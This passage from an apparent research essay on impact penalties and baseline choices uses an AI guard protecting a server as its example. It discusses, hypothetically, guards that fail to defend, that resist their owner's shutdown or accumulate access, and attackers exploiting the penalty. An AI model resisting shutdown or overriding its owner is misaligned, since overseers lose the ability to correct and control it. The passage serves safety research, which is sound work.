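For a network, the simple policy might be a small model trained on routine incidents, which will miss some attacks. Suppose it blocks a fraction q of them, and the penalty uses relative reachability with the simple policy's average outcome as its baseline. The penalty for standing by is then λq/3 under both losses-only and all-changes measures. The penalty for blocking is zero under a losses-only measure and λ(1 − q)/3 under an all-changes measure. If the simple policy stops 80% of attacks, a guard with an all-changes measure gets a penalty of 0.27λ for standing by and 0.07λ for blocking. If the simple policy stops fewer than half, the all-changes penalty is smaller for standing by than for blocking.

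An all-changes measure penalizes a guard for doing better than the default as well as for doing worse. This gives an attacker a new way to exploit the penalty, which is to find an attack that the simple policy never blocks. For that attack q is zero, so the guard incurs the full λ/3 penalty for stopping it, as it would with the noop as the default. Using the simple policy as the default therefore adds a penalty for ignoring routine attacks without reducing the penalty for stopping novel ones. A losses-only measure avoids this, but it also leaves the guard free to accumulate access and to resist shutdown, unless the simple policy lets its owner switch it off and the penalty counts that separately.

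The training also hides part of the designer's decision. A model trained on logged incidents learns which logins the people handling them treated as intrusions, and it may learn their mistakes. If those people regularly locked out staff who were travelling abroad, locking them out becomes the default, and the guard may be penalized for letting them in.

### What people expected the agent to do

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that how impactful an event feels to people depends on how it compares with what they expected to happen, including what they expected the agent to do. He did not intend this as a baseline for a penalty. One reason he gave for using expectations was that an inaction baseline has no obvious starting point in human life. If every other driver's "inaction" means never having left the garage, the roads in the comparison world are always empty, and ordinary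 traffic counts as an impact.

Expectations distinguish the guard from the backup tool. The company expects the guard to block an attack, just as an American waiter expects a tip, but it doesn't expect the backup tool to block one. Expectations also distinguish an attacker from an owner, if people know the owner plans to retire the server.

This baseline would be hard to use as a penalty, however. Shah agrees that it is a counterfactual like the others, that it rests on fuzzy concepts, and that nobody has a clear way to put it into code. Also, if a guard lets many attacks through, people stop expecting it to block them, and standing by becomes the default. To prevent this, a designer would have to fix the expectations in advance, for example in a written description of the guard's duties. Those fixed expectations would then be an expert policy of the kind that Lindner and colleagues suggest.

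### Future tasks and a reference agent that defends

The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues already has a place for a default policy, because the agent gets credit only for future tasks that a reference agent following the default could complete too. In a deterministic world, the credit for each task is

min(V(s), V(s′))

where V(s) is the agent's ability to complete the task from its actual state s, and V(s′) is the reference agent's ability from the default state s′. The smaller value counts, so the agent gains nothing by outperforming the reference agent. This produces the same incentives as losses-only relative reachability.

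In the Sushi environment, the exact agent no longer interfered with the dish when it used this filter, as intended, and the agent that estimated the reward with a neural network interfered only 0.05 times per episode. The rate of side effects in the other environments stayed the same.

Krakovna and colleagues used doing nothing as the default in these experiments and left the choice of other policies to future work. Their proof that the default policy maximizes the auxiliary reward does not depend on which policy it is. With undiscounted reachability and three equally likely tasks, the guard in the server example can get credit for the following number of tasks:

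| Reference agent | Guard blocks | Guard stands by |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Blocks | 2 | 1 |

If the reference agent blocks, the guard has a reason to defend the server. This is not interference by the paper's definition, because the guard is following the default. But the definition does not protect against a bad default. If the reference agent took the sushi away from the diner, taking it would not count as interference either.

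A defending reference agent has a practical advantage if its default is a routine defence that the company has used for years, because the company can learn from existing logs how attackers respond to it. The experimenters let their agent learn the default from its own experience of noops, and it assumed that the world stays unchanged wherever it had not yet tried one. This worked about as well as an exact model. But a guard that has never stood by during an attack would assume that the server survives without it. Its baseline would then be I, and it would have the same motive to resist all change as an agent with a starting-state baseline.

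### Who counts as an attacker

Each of these defaults moves a decision from the task reward to the baseline. To treat blocking as routine, someone has to specify which changes are attacks and what the normal response is. The three-state example does not distinguish an owner from an attacker, so a default that blocks would block both. The designer has to add information to the state to tell them apart, such as a record of who gave the command. If the default misclassifies the owner as an attacker, the guard receives a penalty of λ/3 for letting him retire the server. With the opposite error, the baseline contains the destroyed server, and defending it incurs the original penalty again.

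This is the environment-specific input that Vika wanted to avoid. Lindner and colleagues argue that designers cannot avoid it altogether, because a deviation measure also needs some notion of value. They imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The system may choose a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases more of something harmless, such as oxygen. Whatever the value of λ, the plant either shuts down or may release the toxic waste. The same penalty would discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

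The same question arises in work on language-model agents. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* assumes that every state has a baseline action that can serve as a safe fallback, but declining to act may not be a safe fallback for a guard under attack.

Shah argues more broadly that a penalty can hardly be objective, safe and useful at once. He calls a penalty objective if it does not depend on human values, safe if it prevents every catastrophe, and useful if the agent can still do worthwhile work. In his view, research on impact measures has aimed for objectivity and safety and mostly neglected usefulness. The guarded server is a small example of this conflict. An inaction baseline with an all-changes measure and a large λ requires no judgement about attackers, but it produces a guard that does not defend. The starting-state baseline also requires no such judgement, but its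 guard fights both the attacker and the owner. A default that blocks only attackers can avoid both faults, but it is no longer objective.

Turner replied that the criticism seemed impossible to falsify. He argued that nobody had yet named a goal that AUP could not pursue in some low-impact way, and that a penalty can rule out certain methods without ruling out the goal. He also asked for an example of a catastrophe with a low objective impact. The server example only partly meets the first challenge. Blocking is the only way to save the server, so the penalty applies to the goal itself, but a task reward above λ/3 is enough to overcome it. As for the second challenge, the loss of the server has zero impact under an inaction baseline, but the attacker causes that loss, and Turner designed AUP mainly to stop an AI from causing a catastrophe by seeking power.

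Giving up objectivity matters more in some settings than in others. A company that already has access lists, firewall rules and a written incident procedure has made most of the necessary judgements and could build a default from them. It would still need to revise them regularly, since an attacker with a stolen administrator account satisfies every rule on the list. An agent that has to act among strangers whose rights are in dispute may have no agreed procedure to copy.
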